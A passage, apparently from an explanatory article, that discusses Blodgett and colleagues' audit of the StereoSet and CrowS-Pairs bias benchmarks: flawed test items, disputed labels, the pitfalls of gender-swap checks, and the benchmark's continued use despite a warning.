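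A model would get the same score every time it took such a test, but the score could be misleading. In StereoSet, 6% of the single-sentence tests had no fault. If a model chose the stereotype in all of those and in half of the rest, it would score 53%, close to the supposed ideal of 50%, despite failing every sound test.

The audit's own labels are open to dispute. A pair counted as faultless only if it avoided every item on a long list, so a pair that failed could still be useful as a test. Blodgett and colleagues also rejected a sentence calling a civil servant "a bureaucrat" at heart because they saw no stereotype in it that was relevant or harmful to civil servants, though some civil servants would disagree. Even if the four researchers were too strict about many such cases, the salmon test would be no better.

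Checking a gender-bias label by swapping the gender and seeing whether the judgement changes is harder than it appears. Blodgett and colleagues observe that writers seldom mention a characteristic when it belongs to the dominant group, so swapped sentences often sound unnatural. "As a young married man with two small children, he found it difficult to keep his medical career going" reads oddly because biographies rarely explain a man's career that way. A reader might call the original, about a woman, biased and the swapped version only strange. The strangeness is some evidence of an unequal convention, but it doesn't show whether the cataloguer who wrote the original followed that convention or reported a fact.

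The CrowS-Pairs developers later cited the audit in a warning on the dataset's page, which says the dataset may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models. The benchmark remained in use; for example, Meta reported CrowS-Pairs scores when it introduced its LLaMA models in 2023.
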